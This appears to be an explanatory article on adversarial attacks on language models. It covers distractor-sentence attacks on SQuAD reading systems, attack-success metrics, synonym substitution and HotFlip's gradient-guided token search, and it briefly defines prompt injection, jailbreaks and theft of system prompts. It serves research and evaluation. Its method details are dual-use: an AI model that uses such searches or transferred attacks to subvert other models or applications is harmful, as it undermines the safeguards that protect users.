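# Adversarial attacks on language models, from misleading sentences in reading tests to prompt injection and data leakage

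## What is an adversarial attack on a language model, and how is its effect measured?

A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a large body of text and uses them to answer questions or to write. An adversarial attack on such a model is an input chosen to make it fail. Every model gets some inputs wrong, and an attacker searches for those inputs or makes new ones. The idea is older than today's models. In 2004, researchers showed that senders could get past simple spam filters by altering their messages, and in 2013 others made image classifiers mislabel pictures by making changes too slight for a person to notice. Jia and Liang (2017) began this work on systems that answer questions about a text. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, they more than halved the average score of sixteen systems by adding one misleading sentence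 to each paragraph.

Attackers have different goals. Some want the model to give a wrong answer, such as naming the wrong person or labeling a hostile review as friendly. Others want it to drop its user's task and follow an instruction they planted in its input, which practitioners call prompt injection. Still others want it to disclose information it holds or can access, such as its hidden instructions, passages of its training data or a user's private files. An attack can combine these goals; for example, a planted instruction may tell the model to send out private files.

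In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) instead sort attacks by the property of the system that breaks. Their taxonomy, the standard official one, counts both wrong answers and obedience to planted instructions as violations of integrity, and data leakage as a compromise of privacy. It also includes attacks on availability, which stop a system from serving its users, and misuse, in which users bypass the restrictions on a model's output. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which covers models that take images as well as text, separates wrong outputs from planted instructions. This distinction is worth keeping because a wrong answer affects one reply, while a model that follows an attacker's instructions can do whatever the application around it permits.

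### How a model takes in text

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. The model computes only with these numbers. Training gives similar embeddings to words that appear in similar surroundings. In GloVe, a collection of word embeddings that Jia and Liang used with 100 numbers per word, the embedding of "NBC" is close to that of "ABC". The model's context is all the text it is given at one time. In a reading test, this is a paragraph and a question. In a chatbot, it is the whole conversation and anything else the application has added.

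The question-answering systems of 2017 could only select an answer from the paragraph they were given. BiDAF and Match-LSTM, the two designs that Jia and Liang studied most closely, estimate which words begin and end the answer and return the text from one to the other, called a span. An attacker can at worst make them return the wrong span. A generative model instead assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the context and repeats. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same input can produce different replies. The output can be any text, including a secret or a command to another program.

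Training a model to predict the next token is not enough to make it do as people ask, so developers train it further on examples of good replies and on people's preferences between replies. The result is an instruction-following model, the kind behind today's chatbots. A company that builds an application on one usually places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's text. Many applications also add documents, web pages or emails to the context. In an agent, the model's output can also call tools, for example to browse, read files or send messages, and the results are added to the context for the next step. The developer's rules, the user's question and a stranger's web page all reach the model as tokens. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of these applications to this single design fact, that instructions and data share the same channel.

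### The SQuAD test and the F1 score

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built the test used in the first of these attacks, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*). It contains 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. The researchers drew the articles at random from the 10,000 ranked highest by links within English Wikipedia, and dropped paragraphs shorter than 500 characters. Paid crowdworkers wrote up to five questions on each paragraph, using a web page that blocked copying and pasting to encourage them to use their own words. They highlighted each answer in the text, so every correct answer is a span of the paragraph, which makes marking easy to automate.

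The usual mark is the F1 score, which measures the overlap in words between the system's answer and the correct one. Precision is the share of the answer's words that belong to the correct answer. Recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the system found. F1 is their harmonic mean, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

$$F_1 = 100 \times \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

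If the correct answer to a question is "John Elway" and a system replies "Elway", its precision is 1, because its only word is right, and its recall is 1/2, because it found one of the two words. Its F1 score is 100 × (2 × 1 × ½) / (1 + ½), or about 67. The reply "Jeff Dean" shares no word with the correct answer and scores 0. Under exact match, a stricter measure, "Elway" also scores 0. Both measures ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". When several people have supplied answers to a question, the system gets its best score against any of those answers. Its overall F1 is the average over all questions.

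F1 measures only word overlap, so a reply that runs two names together, "John Elway Jeff Dean", would also earn 67. People lose marks for differences in wording too. Rajpurkar and colleagues put human performance at 86.8 F1 but only 77.0 on exact match, and most of the mismatches came from inessential words, such as the difference between "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough".

Models quickly caught up with people. The best model in the 2016 paper scored 51.0. A year later the leading system scored 84.7, while the human score had risen to 91.2. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) reported a score of 95.1 both for a model called XLNet and for a group of researchers who had practised on the task.

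Miller and colleagues also wrote new SQuAD-style questions about Amazon product reviews. XLNet's score fell by 13.4 points on them, and the researchers' own score fell by 3.0. Nobody wrote those reviews to mislead a machine, so a large drop in score is not by itself a sign of an attack. The drop does show how much an average score on familiar text can overstate a system's ability. An adversary exploits the same weakness further by choosing inputs for the damage they do.

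### Adversaries and adversarial accuracy

Jia and Liang gave this selection a precise form. Write *p* for the paragraph, *q* for the question, *a* for the correct answer and *f* for the system under test. The ordinary score of *f* over a test set *D*, its standard accuracy, is an average:

$$\text{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} v\big((p,q,a), f\big)$$

Here *v* is the F1 score between the correct answer *a* and the system's answer *f(p, q)*. An adversary *A* is a function that takes the triple (*p*, *q*, *a*), and in some cases the system *f* as well, and returns a new triple (*p′*, *q′*, *a′*). Adversarial accuracy is the same average after the adversary has done its work:

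$$\text{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D} v\big(A(p,q,a,f), f\big)$$

The Elway question comes from one of their examples. BiDAF answered it correctly at first, but answered "Jeff Dean" after the adversary added a sentence about another quarterback to the paragraph. The question and the correct answer did not change, and *v* fell from 100 to 0. If the test had one other question, and BiDAF answered it perfectly both times, standard accuracy would be 100 and adversarial accuracy would be 50.

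The second formula is meaningful only if the adversary's new triple meets two conditions. It must be valid, meaning that a person who reads *p′* and *q′* would still give *a′* as the answer. Otherwise, an adversary could declare any nonsense correct and reduce every system's score to zero. The new triple must also be close to the original. If the adversary could substitute a much harder paragraph, the score would reflect that paragraph's difficulty and could not be compared with the first score.

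Closeness is easy to define for images but awkward to define for text. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) defines it for images as a limit on distance, ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε, which means that the altered image *x′* may differ from the original *x* by no more than a small amount ε. A picture of a panda still looks like a panda after a change within that limit. In text, changing a single name or date can change what a sentence states. Jia and Liang required only that the new example be "close" in some sense, and met this condition by leaving the original paragraph intact and adding to it.

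The two conditions fit attacks that aim at a wrong answer, but they fit the other goals less well. For example, someone who wants to read an application's system prompt has no reason to keep the request close to an ordinary question.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the numbers set in training, and can use them to compute gradients. A gradient gives the direction and rate at which a small change to each number in the input would move the output, so the attacker can calculate which changes to make. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and look at the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, because they need only the interface that ordinary users have, and white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst case. They also class adaptive attacks, which are designed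 with knowledge of the defence, as white-box. Researchers have often published defences after testing them against weak attacks, and stronger attacks have then broken them.

Some black-box systems return a probability with each answer, and others return only the answer. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) calls these two settings soft-label and hard-label. Probabilities help an attacker because they show when a change to the input has made the right answer slightly less likely, even if the model still gives the same answer.

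An attacker who cannot examine the target at all may still build an attack on another model and try it on the target. The attack transfers if it works there too. In Jia and Liang's tests, sentences selected for their effect on Match-LSTM lowered BiDAF's score from 75.5 F1 to 40.3, while sentences selected against BiDAF itself lowered it to 34.3. Most of the effect transferred, though other kinds of added text transferred much less well. Transfer is also why models with public weights matter to the security of closed ones, because anyone can download such a model, use its gradients to build an attack, and try that attack on a commercial service.

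Attacks also differ in how specific a result they need. An untargeted attack on the Elway question succeeds if the system gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the system gives the answer the attacker chose beforehand. Attempts to plant instructions or steal data are nearly always targeted, because a random error doesn't help the attacker.

### Attack success rate

F1 compares a model's answer with a correct one, and there is no correct answer when the attacker's aim is to have an email forwarded. For such goals, researchers report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. If a model acts on 30 of 200 planted instructions, the rate is 15%. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found this measure in 66 of 76 papers on red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its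 faults.

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many tries were made. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the rate usually counts goals rather than single attacks, and that many studies treat a goal as reached if any of many tries succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A 1% chance per try becomes a 98% chance over 392 tries.

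In a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are methods for getting round a model's restrictions, one scored 89% and the other 31%. But for the first, a scoring program had picked the most promising of 392 replies to each request, while the second got only one reply per request. Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone by sending 160 requests, with no jailbreak added, to the model Llama 2 7B fifty times each, on a setting that makes replies more random. They got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, under a similar though not identical method of judging.

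A person at a chat window can keep trying, so the best result of many tries is a fair measure of that danger. An email that an assistant will process only once is closer to a single try, so the single-try success rate suits it better. It is a mistake to compare one kind of figure directly with the other.

Somebody or something must also decide whether each attempt succeeded, and this judge makes mistakes. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate that a study will report, on average, is

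$$\text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems where half of all attacks succeed and the judge is right 80% of the time. If the judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30 on the first system, the reported attack success rate is 60%. If those rates are 0.76 and 0.16 on the second, the reported success rate is 46%, so the second system looks safer even though both are equally vulnerable.

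Real judges differ by an even larger factor. Wan and colleagues gave the same 520 replies from a Llama 3 model to eight automatic judges. The lowest share counted as successful attacks was 1.9% and the highest was 7.7%, while one of the researchers, who labelled the replies by hand, counted 5.0%. Most of the excess in the highest count came from replies in which the model had refused the request. The judge with the lowest count also rated Llama 3 as harder to attack than the older Llama 2, while the judge with the highest count rated it as easier.

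These disputes concern harmful content, and people disagree about what counts as harmful. Theft is simpler to score, because a program can check whether a message went to the attacker's address or whether a secret string appears in the reply. But if a model paraphrases half of its system prompt, the researcher still has to decide how much disclosure counts as success.

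## Why did one added sentence make reading-comprehension systems answer wrongly?

Most reading-comprehension systems of 2017 used the shortcut of picking a phrase of the right type, such as a date or a person's name, from a part of the paragraph that contained many of the question's words. This usually gave the correct answer because few Wikipedia paragraphs contain two places that fit. Jia and Liang added a second by writing a distractor sentence, which resembles the question but does not answer it. They put it at the end of the paragraph because at the beginning it would have stood where readers expect a topic sentence, and in the middle it could have separated a pronoun from the name it refers to.

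The adversary adds text *s* to the paragraph *p* but leaves the question *q* and the correct answer *a* unchanged, turning (*p*, *q*, *a*) into (*p* + *s*, *q*, *a*). The new example is valid as long as *s* does not contradict *a*. Jia and Liang built four such adversaries, which differ in how they choose *s*.

### How AddSent writes a distractor

AddSent, the main adversary, works in four steps. In one of the paper's examples, the question is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

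1. **Change what the question asks.** The program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and replaces names and numbers with the nearest GloVe word of the same part of speech. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If the program finds nothing to replace, it gives up and leaves the paragraph alone.
2. **Choose a false answer.** The program sorts the correct answer into one of 26 types. The researchers had picked one false answer for each type in advance, which is why so many of their distractors about people feature "Jeff Dean". The answer to the ABC question counts as a general proper noun, and the false answer for that type is "Central Park".
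3. **Turn the question into a statement.** About 50 handwritten rules combine the altered question with the false answer. The result here is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. **Repair the grammar.** Five crowdworkers each edit the sentence, and three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.

This leaves up to five sentences. AddSent tries each one on the system under attack and keeps the one that produces the worst answer, so it needs only black-box access and a few queries.

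Step 1 keeps the example valid because a sentence about NBC's foreign business doesn't answer a question about ABC's domestic business. Jia and Liang checked 100 of the distractors that had fooled the ensemble version of BiDAF, which combines several trained copies of the model. Only one could be read as answering the original question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven others had small grammatical errors.

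### AddOneSent, AddAny and AddCommon

AddOneSent picks one of the approved sentences at random, without querying the system. Every system therefore gets the same text, written by someone who knows nothing about the systems except that they probably use the shortcut.

AddAny gives up on grammar. It starts with ten words drawn at random from the 1,000 most common in a standard collection of English texts, then goes through the ten positions in random order and tries to improve each. The candidates for a position are 20 more random common words and every word of the question. For each candidate, the program adds the whole sequence to the paragraph and asks the system for its probability distribution over answers. It keeps the word that gives the lowest expected F1 score:

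$$\sum_{\hat{a}} P(\hat{a} \mid p + s, q) \times F_1(\hat{a}, a)$$

Here *â* stands for each answer the system might give. The top answer's score alone would be a poor guide, because it stays the same through many small changes and then jumps.

The search stops as soon as the system's top answer shares no word with the correct one. If three passes over the ten positions don't achieve this, the program starts four more random sequences and improves all five for three further passes. With a ten-word question, the full search can take around 5,400 queries. The finished sequences are gibberish full of words from the question. Jia and Liang checked 100 of them and found none that contradicted the correct answer.

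AddCommon runs the same search without the question words, to test whether meaningless common words are enough.

### What happened to the scores

Jia and Liang tested single and ensemble versions of Match-LSTM and BiDAF against all four adversaries, using 1,000 randomly chosen questions from SQuAD's development set. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Added text | Match-LSTM | Match-LSTM ensemble | BiDAF | BiDAF ensemble |
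|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
| AddOneSent | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
| AddSent | 27.3 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 34.2 |
| AddCommon | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 |
| AddAny | 7.6 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

The average score under AddAny was 6.7. Ensembles gave little protection, although they are usually more accurate than single models, and BiDAF's ensemble scored lower than its single model under AddAny.

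Because the researchers had access to these four systems while designing the attacks, they also tested AddSent on twelve published systems they had not used before. The average score across all sixteen fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The ranking also changed. ReasoNet's ensemble had the highest ordinary score, 81.1, but fell to 39.4, while both versions of Mnemonic Reader stayed above 46. Mnemonic Reader compares distant parts of the paragraph with one another, and Jia and Liang suggested, but did not test, that this helps it gather all the evidence for the correct answer.

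AddOneSent lowered the sixteen systems' average score to 46.6. So nearly three quarters of the drop under AddSent came from simply adding a distractor, and the last ten points came from choosing the most damaging of several distractors for each system.

### Why people's scores need a different comparison

Jia and Liang also tested people on the same paragraphs, because we would learn little about machines from a distractor that also confuses people. Three crowdworkers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. People scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs, 79.5 under AddSent and 89.2 under AddOneSent.

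Most of the 13.1-point drop under AddSent comes from the way AddSent picks its sentence. It tests up to five versions of a question, each on a separate group of people, and counts only the worst result. People make careless mistakes even on easy questions, and these add up across groups just as successes add up over repeated attacks. If each of five groups answered 3% of questions wrongly at random, about 14% of questions would get a wrong answer from at least one group, even with no distractor.

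AddOneSent shows each question once, so it gives the fairer comparison between people and systems. People lost 3.4 points under it, while the sixteen systems lost about 29. The wrong answers also suggest that the added sentence misled systems more than people. When people answered the original question correctly but failed under attack, they chose something from the added sentence in only 27.3% of cases, compared with 96.6% for the four main systems.

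### The shortcut behind the errors

Earlier in 2017, *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe) had described the shortcut. One SQuAD question asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The paragraph mentions building activity in one sentence, then lists several buildings with their dates in another. A careful reader connects the two sentences, but a program can skip this step and return the date nearest to the words "St. Kazimierz Church", since "when" calls for a date.

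Weissenborn and colleagues built a simple system called FastQA to see how far this shortcut could go. They started with a standard network that read the paragraph without knowing the question's words, which scored 58.2 F1. Adding one number to each word of the paragraph, 1 if the word also appeared in the question and 0 if it did not, raised the score to 71.8. With a few more additions, FastQA reached 77.1 on the official test, against 77.3 for the more elaborate BiDAF. When the researchers checked some of FastQA's answers by hand, they found that the shortcut would have produced 44 of the 50 correct answers and accounted for 35 of the 55 errors. These are small samples from one system, and the claim that other systems worked the same way rests mainly on their similar scores.

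AddSent's distractors fit the shortcut closely because the false answer has the right type and the words around it come from the question. Jia and Liang's results fit this explanation. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question. In a long question, many other words stay the same and draw the system to the distractor, but in a short one, a single change can make the distractor irrelevant. Of the questions that BiDAF's ensemble still answered correctly, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those it got wrong. The ensemble also did better when the original paragraph repeated the question's exact wording. Four consecutive words from the question appeared in the paragraph for 41.5% of its successes and 21.0% of its failures.

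Some of the wrong answers barely answered the question. When the question was "How does Kenya curb corruption?" and the added sentence was about Tanzania curbing corruption, the answer was "corruption". BiDAF chooses the start and end of its answer separately, and sometimes only the end moved to the added sentence. In 5% of the single BiDAF model's failures, the answer was more than 29 words long, longer than any correct answer in the development set.

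Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, looked inside a newer system, with an F1 score of 84.6, to find which question words it used. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from an empty question *x′* and moves in small steps to the real question *x*. At each step it records how strongly each input number affects the probability *F* of the system's answer. The share of input *i* is

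$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

and the shares add up to the difference in probability between the real question and the empty one. A word with a share near zero had almost no influence on the answer.

A distractor was more likely to fool the system if it kept the question words that strongly influenced the system's answer. In one question about a Super Bowl, the word "Super" had little influence, and a distractor about a "Champ Bowl" worked. In another, about where the state of Victoria ranks in Australia, "Australia" had a strong influence. A distractor about New Zealand failed, but one that kept the word "Australia" worked. Mudrakarta and colleagues also examined 1,000 AddSent distractors for questions that the system normally answered correctly, and 508 of them fooled it. When the distractor lacked a noun or adjective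 that influenced its answer, 63% of attacks failed. Otherwise 40% failed, so keeping these words did not guarantee success.

The shortcut does not explain all the errors. AddCommon's sequences contain only common words, with no planted answer or words taken from the question, yet they lowered the four systems' scores by about 30 points. These sequences may exploit quirks in one system's weights more than a tendency shared across systems.

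Results on transfer between systems support the same conclusion. AddSent's distractors lose little of their effect on systems they were not chosen for, as the earlier figures for Match-LSTM and BiDAF showed, while AddAny's sequences lose most of theirs. Sequences built against BiDAF cut its score to 4.8 but left Match-LSTM at 58.4, and those built against Match-LSTM left BiDAF at 57.1. The main exception was between closely related models, where sequences built against BiDAF's ensemble lowered the single BiDAF model's score to 25.0. An attacker who cannot query the target is therefore better off using a plausible sentence than an optimised but meaningless word sequence.

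### Overstability and oversensitivity

Before 2017, research on adversarial examples mostly dealt with images. In an example that Xu and colleagues reproduce, a classifier shows oversensitivity when it labels a picture of a panda "gibbon" after a slight change that leaves the content the same.

Jia and Liang found the opposite fault, which they named overstability. The sentences "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" are about different people and different years. A system that accepts either one as the answer to a question about Tesla is overstable because it fails to distinguish their meanings.

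Systems also ignored changes to the question. Mudrakarta and colleagues tested a model that answers questions about pictures. Asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", it correctly replied "very", and it gave the same reply when they changed "symmetrical" to "spherical". When they deleted every word except "color" from every question in the test, the model kept more than half of its accuracy. With empty questions, it kept 44% of its accuracy because it could often guess from the picture.

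Yet the same model's accuracy fell from 61.1% to 32.5% when the researchers put the harmless phrase "in not many words" before each question. So one model can be both overstable and oversensitive, depending on which words change.

Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, trace both faults partly to embeddings. They imagine a paragraph in which New York has been America's largest city since the 1790s and Philadelphia was the largest in the 1780s. If the question is about Canada instead of America, the paragraph doesn't answer it, but the system still replies "New York" because the two countries' names have similar embeddings and its input barely changes. If the question uses "the nineties of the 18th century" instead of "1790s", the meaning is the same but the embeddings are very different, and the system may switch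 to "Philadelphia".

This account also explains why AddSent's first step was so effective. The nearest GloVe neighbour of a name has a different meaning, but a network represents the two words almost identically. Zhou and colleagues add that existing remedies addressed only one of the two faults. For example, making a system react more strongly to changed words does not help it recognise a paraphrase.

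### Typing errors and rewordings

Machine translation provided clear evidence of oversensitivity in language systems. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) swapped two neighbouring letters inside every word of four letters or more. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. On German-to-English translation, the score of Nematus, a leading system at the time, fell from 34.2 to 3.4.

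Swapping letters in nearly every long word is a severe test, so the researchers also collected real mistakes from Wikipedia's edit history and from language learners' writing. These affected about 40% of the German words, and Nematus scored 10.7. Google Translate fell from 38.7 to 18.6 on the same kind of text, and a spelling checker raised its score only to 25.0. A German speaker easily translated a heavily scrambled sentence. None of these errors were chosen to be especially harmful, so a deliberate attack could do more damage with fewer changes. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a program used a classifier's gradients to find one letter to change in a news sentence about Soweto. Changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier label the story science and technology instead of world news.

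Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for rewordings that, unlike typing errors, would seem normal to a reader. They generated paraphrases by machine translation into other languages and back, kept those that changed a model's answer, and extracted general rules from them. On SQuAD, adding a second question mark to the end of a question turned 3% of a model's correct answers into wrong ones. Asked "How long is the Rhine?", the model answered 1,230 km, but with the second question mark it answered "more than 1,050,000". Shortening "What is" to "What's" did the same to 1% of correct answers. These percentages are small compared with AddSent's, but each rule is a single fixed edit, not tailored to the particular question.

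Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, changed sentence structure instead. They trained a network on millions of paraphrase pairs to rewrite a sentence to match a given grammatical template. One film review said that there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer. The network moved "in watching the child suffer" to the front, and a classifier that had correctly labelled the sentence negative now labelled it positive. The researchers made up to ten paraphrases of each sentence and counted the example as broken if any of them changed a correct prediction. They broke 41.8% of examples in a test of sentiment (whether a text is favourable or hostile) and 33.8% in a test of whether one sentence follows from another. However, when crowdworkers labelled a sample of the paraphrases, only about 77% of their labels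 matched the originals. Some of the examples counted as broken therefore came from paraphrases that had changed the correct answer.

### How hard it is to keep the meaning

Replacing single words with synonyms looks safer than rewriting whole sentences. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) built one of the first attacks of this kind in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. Their program picks a word and finds its close neighbours in an embedding space that others had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. It uses a language model to remove candidates that do not fit the context, then keeps the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label. To search for combinations of changes, it uses a genetic algorithm, a method modelled on natural selection. It makes 60 altered copies of the text, combines the most successful ones, alters the results again,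 and repeats for up to 20 rounds.

The program changed the classifier's label for 97% of the film reviews it attacked, replacing 14.7% of the words on average. In one case, the label changed from negative to positive when the program replaced "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying" and changed a few other words. The program succeeded on 70% of the shorter texts in an inference test. Twenty volunteers labelled 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of their labels matched the original sentiment.

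A year later, *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) reported similar success using an attack called TextFooler against BERT, a much stronger language model from Google. The paper also concluded from human studies that the altered texts were grammatical and close in meaning to the originals.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, checked the output of both attacks and disagreed. They thought earlier studies were wrong to ask people whether the sentences were similar, because two sentences that differ by a few words can look similar even if those words reverse the meaning. They instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *TextFooler* averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the 4 that would mean people agreed. In one *TextFooler* example, a "riveting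 and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and a classifier that labels the new version negative may be right.

The volunteers' 92.3% and the rating of 2.70 can both be right because they measure different things. A hostile review can stay hostile when its details change, which is enough to make it a valid example for testing a sentiment classifier. This looser standard works less well for tasks where details decide the answer. *AdvExpander* (2020) had crowdworkers label question pairs altered by *TextFooler*, where the task is to decide whether two questions ask the same thing. Their accuracy fell to 71.5%, mostly because of bad synonyms, such as "mechanised engineer" for "mechanical engineer".

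Morris and colleagues then tightened *TextFooler*'s rules. The attack compares two words by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. The researchers raised the required minimum from 0.5 to 0.9, set a similar limit for whole sentences and added a grammar checker. People now agreed, on average, that the altered sentences kept their meaning. The attack's success rate against BERT on five datasets fell from between 85% and 95% to between 5% and 15%. Some of the remaining successes are hard to attribute to a change in meaning. BERT correctly classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative but changed its answer when "film" became "films".

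The same study found that *TextFooler* had reported better results than the genetic attack because it accepted worse synonyms. When both followed the same rules, the genetic search did better, by 95.0% to 91.1% with loose rules and by 12.0% to 10.6% with strict ones, although it needed more than 40 times as many queries.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had people judge individual word substitutions from four attacks on BERT. From these ratings, they estimated that 96% to 99% of complete attacks did not preserve the text's meaning, and concluded that the attacks succeed mainly by feeding the model poor text. That conclusion is probably too strong for oversensitivity in general, since the study covered only word substitution and the double question mark needs no synonym. But it does mean that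 success rates of 90% and more reflect loose rules about which substitutions are allowed as much as weak models. AddSent's distractors are less open to this criticism because they leave the original paragraph unchanged.

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), crowdworkers changed texts one word at a time while watching how a sentiment model responded. They produced many adversarial examples that kept the original meaning, and they needed far fewer attempts than automated attacks did. But their texts read no more naturally than those from the best automated attacks.

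The attacker's purpose also affects how strict the rules should be. Morris and colleagues note that someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker must keep it grammatical. Someone distributing a pirated document can be less careful, because its readers know it has been altered and do not mind.

Researchers are still trying to make word substitution preserve meaning better. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, again use a genetic algorithm, and take replacement words from GloVe to keep the new text close in meaning to the original. But closeness in GloVe doesn't reliably indicate similar meaning, since AddSent used it to find names with a different meaning.

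## How does a program search for words that change a model's answer?

AddAny could need thousands of queries to find damaging words for a single paragraph. An attacker with white-box access can search far more efficiently by using the model's gradients to estimate the effect of each possible word.

Gradients are easier to use on images than on text. A program can shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the model's error, and the result is still an image. But each token has one fixed embedding, and a slightly shifted embedding usually matches no token. The program therefore has to replace whole tokens, and it can't test every combination, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token sequences.

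A program could take the small step anyway and then move to the nearest real token. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a method that directly estimates the effect of jumping to each token. Both methods searched for three words that, when placed before favourable film reviews, would make a classifier call them unfavourable. The classifier got 91% of these reviews right without added words, 68% with the nearest-token method's words, and 9% with the direct method's words.

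### Estimating the effect of a swap

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the direct estimate for classifiers that read text one character at a time. Its program made the change from "mood" to "mooP" that caused a classifier to label the Soweto story as science news.

The estimate uses the loss, a number that is low when the model gives a chosen answer a high probability. In a targeted attack the chosen answer is the attacker's, so the program tries to lower the loss. Write *e* for the embedding of the current token, *e′* for the embedding of a possible replacement, and ∇*L* for the gradient of the loss at *e*. Close to *e*, the loss changes at a nearly constant rate in each direction, which gives a first-order approximation:

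$$L(e') \approx L(e) + (e' - e)^{\top} \nabla L$$

The last term multiplies the change in each coordinate by the rate at which the loss changes along that coordinate, and adds up the results. Since *L(e)* is the same for every candidate, the program can ignore it and pick the replacement

$$\underset{e' \in \mathcal{V}}{\arg\min} \; (e' - e)^{\top} \nabla L$$

where 𝒱 is the set of all token embeddings in the model's vocabulary.

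Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, but this invented example uses two. Suppose the current embedding is (1, 0) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2).

| Candidate | Move from (1, 0) | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1 × 0.5) + (1 × −0.2) = −0.7 |
| (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (0 × 0.5) + (2 × −0.2) = −0.4 |
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (1 × 0.5) + (0 × −0.2) = +0.5 |

The program tries (0, 1) first.

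Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the calculation with one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the position of the chosen character and 0 everywhere else. The estimated effect of changing character *a* to character *b* is the gradient at *b*'s position minus the gradient at *a*'s. *ADAPT* (2026) explains that the two versions are linked because looking up an embedding gives the same result as multiplying a one-hot vector by the table of embeddings. Each token's one-hot gradient is therefore its embedding multiplied by ∇*L*. In the example, this is 0.5 for the current token and −0.2 for (0, 1), so the difference is again −0.7. Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted any wrong answer, so they measured the loss on the correct label and chose the swap that raised it most.

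The method needs only one forward pass, which runs the model on the text, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, to score every possible swap. Testing each swap exactly would take about 14,000 forward passes for a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70.

But the estimate can be wrong. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which uses a similar search to find faulty tokens, points out that the approximation is most accurate close to the current embedding, and a replacement token may be far away. The program therefore has to confirm the choice with a real forward pass. If the pass shows that (0, 1) raises the loss by 0.1 while (1, 2) lowers it by 0.3, the program should keep (1, 2), although the estimate ranked it second.

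### Searching for several changes at once

The best single change may not belong to the best combination, so HotFlip and its successors use beam search, which keeps several partial solutions instead of only the best one. HotFlip makes one change, computes new gradients for the altered text, and adds the estimated effect of the next change to the running total. With *b* partial solutions and *r* changes, this takes on the order of *br* forward and backward passes. Testing every swap exactly would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet.

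Ebrahimi and colleagues' program kept ten partial solutions and could change up to 10% of a news text's characters. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of texts, even when success required the classifier to be 90% confident in the wrong label. A black-box attacker that tried random character changes succeeded less often. People's median accuracy fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%, so most altered texts remained clear.

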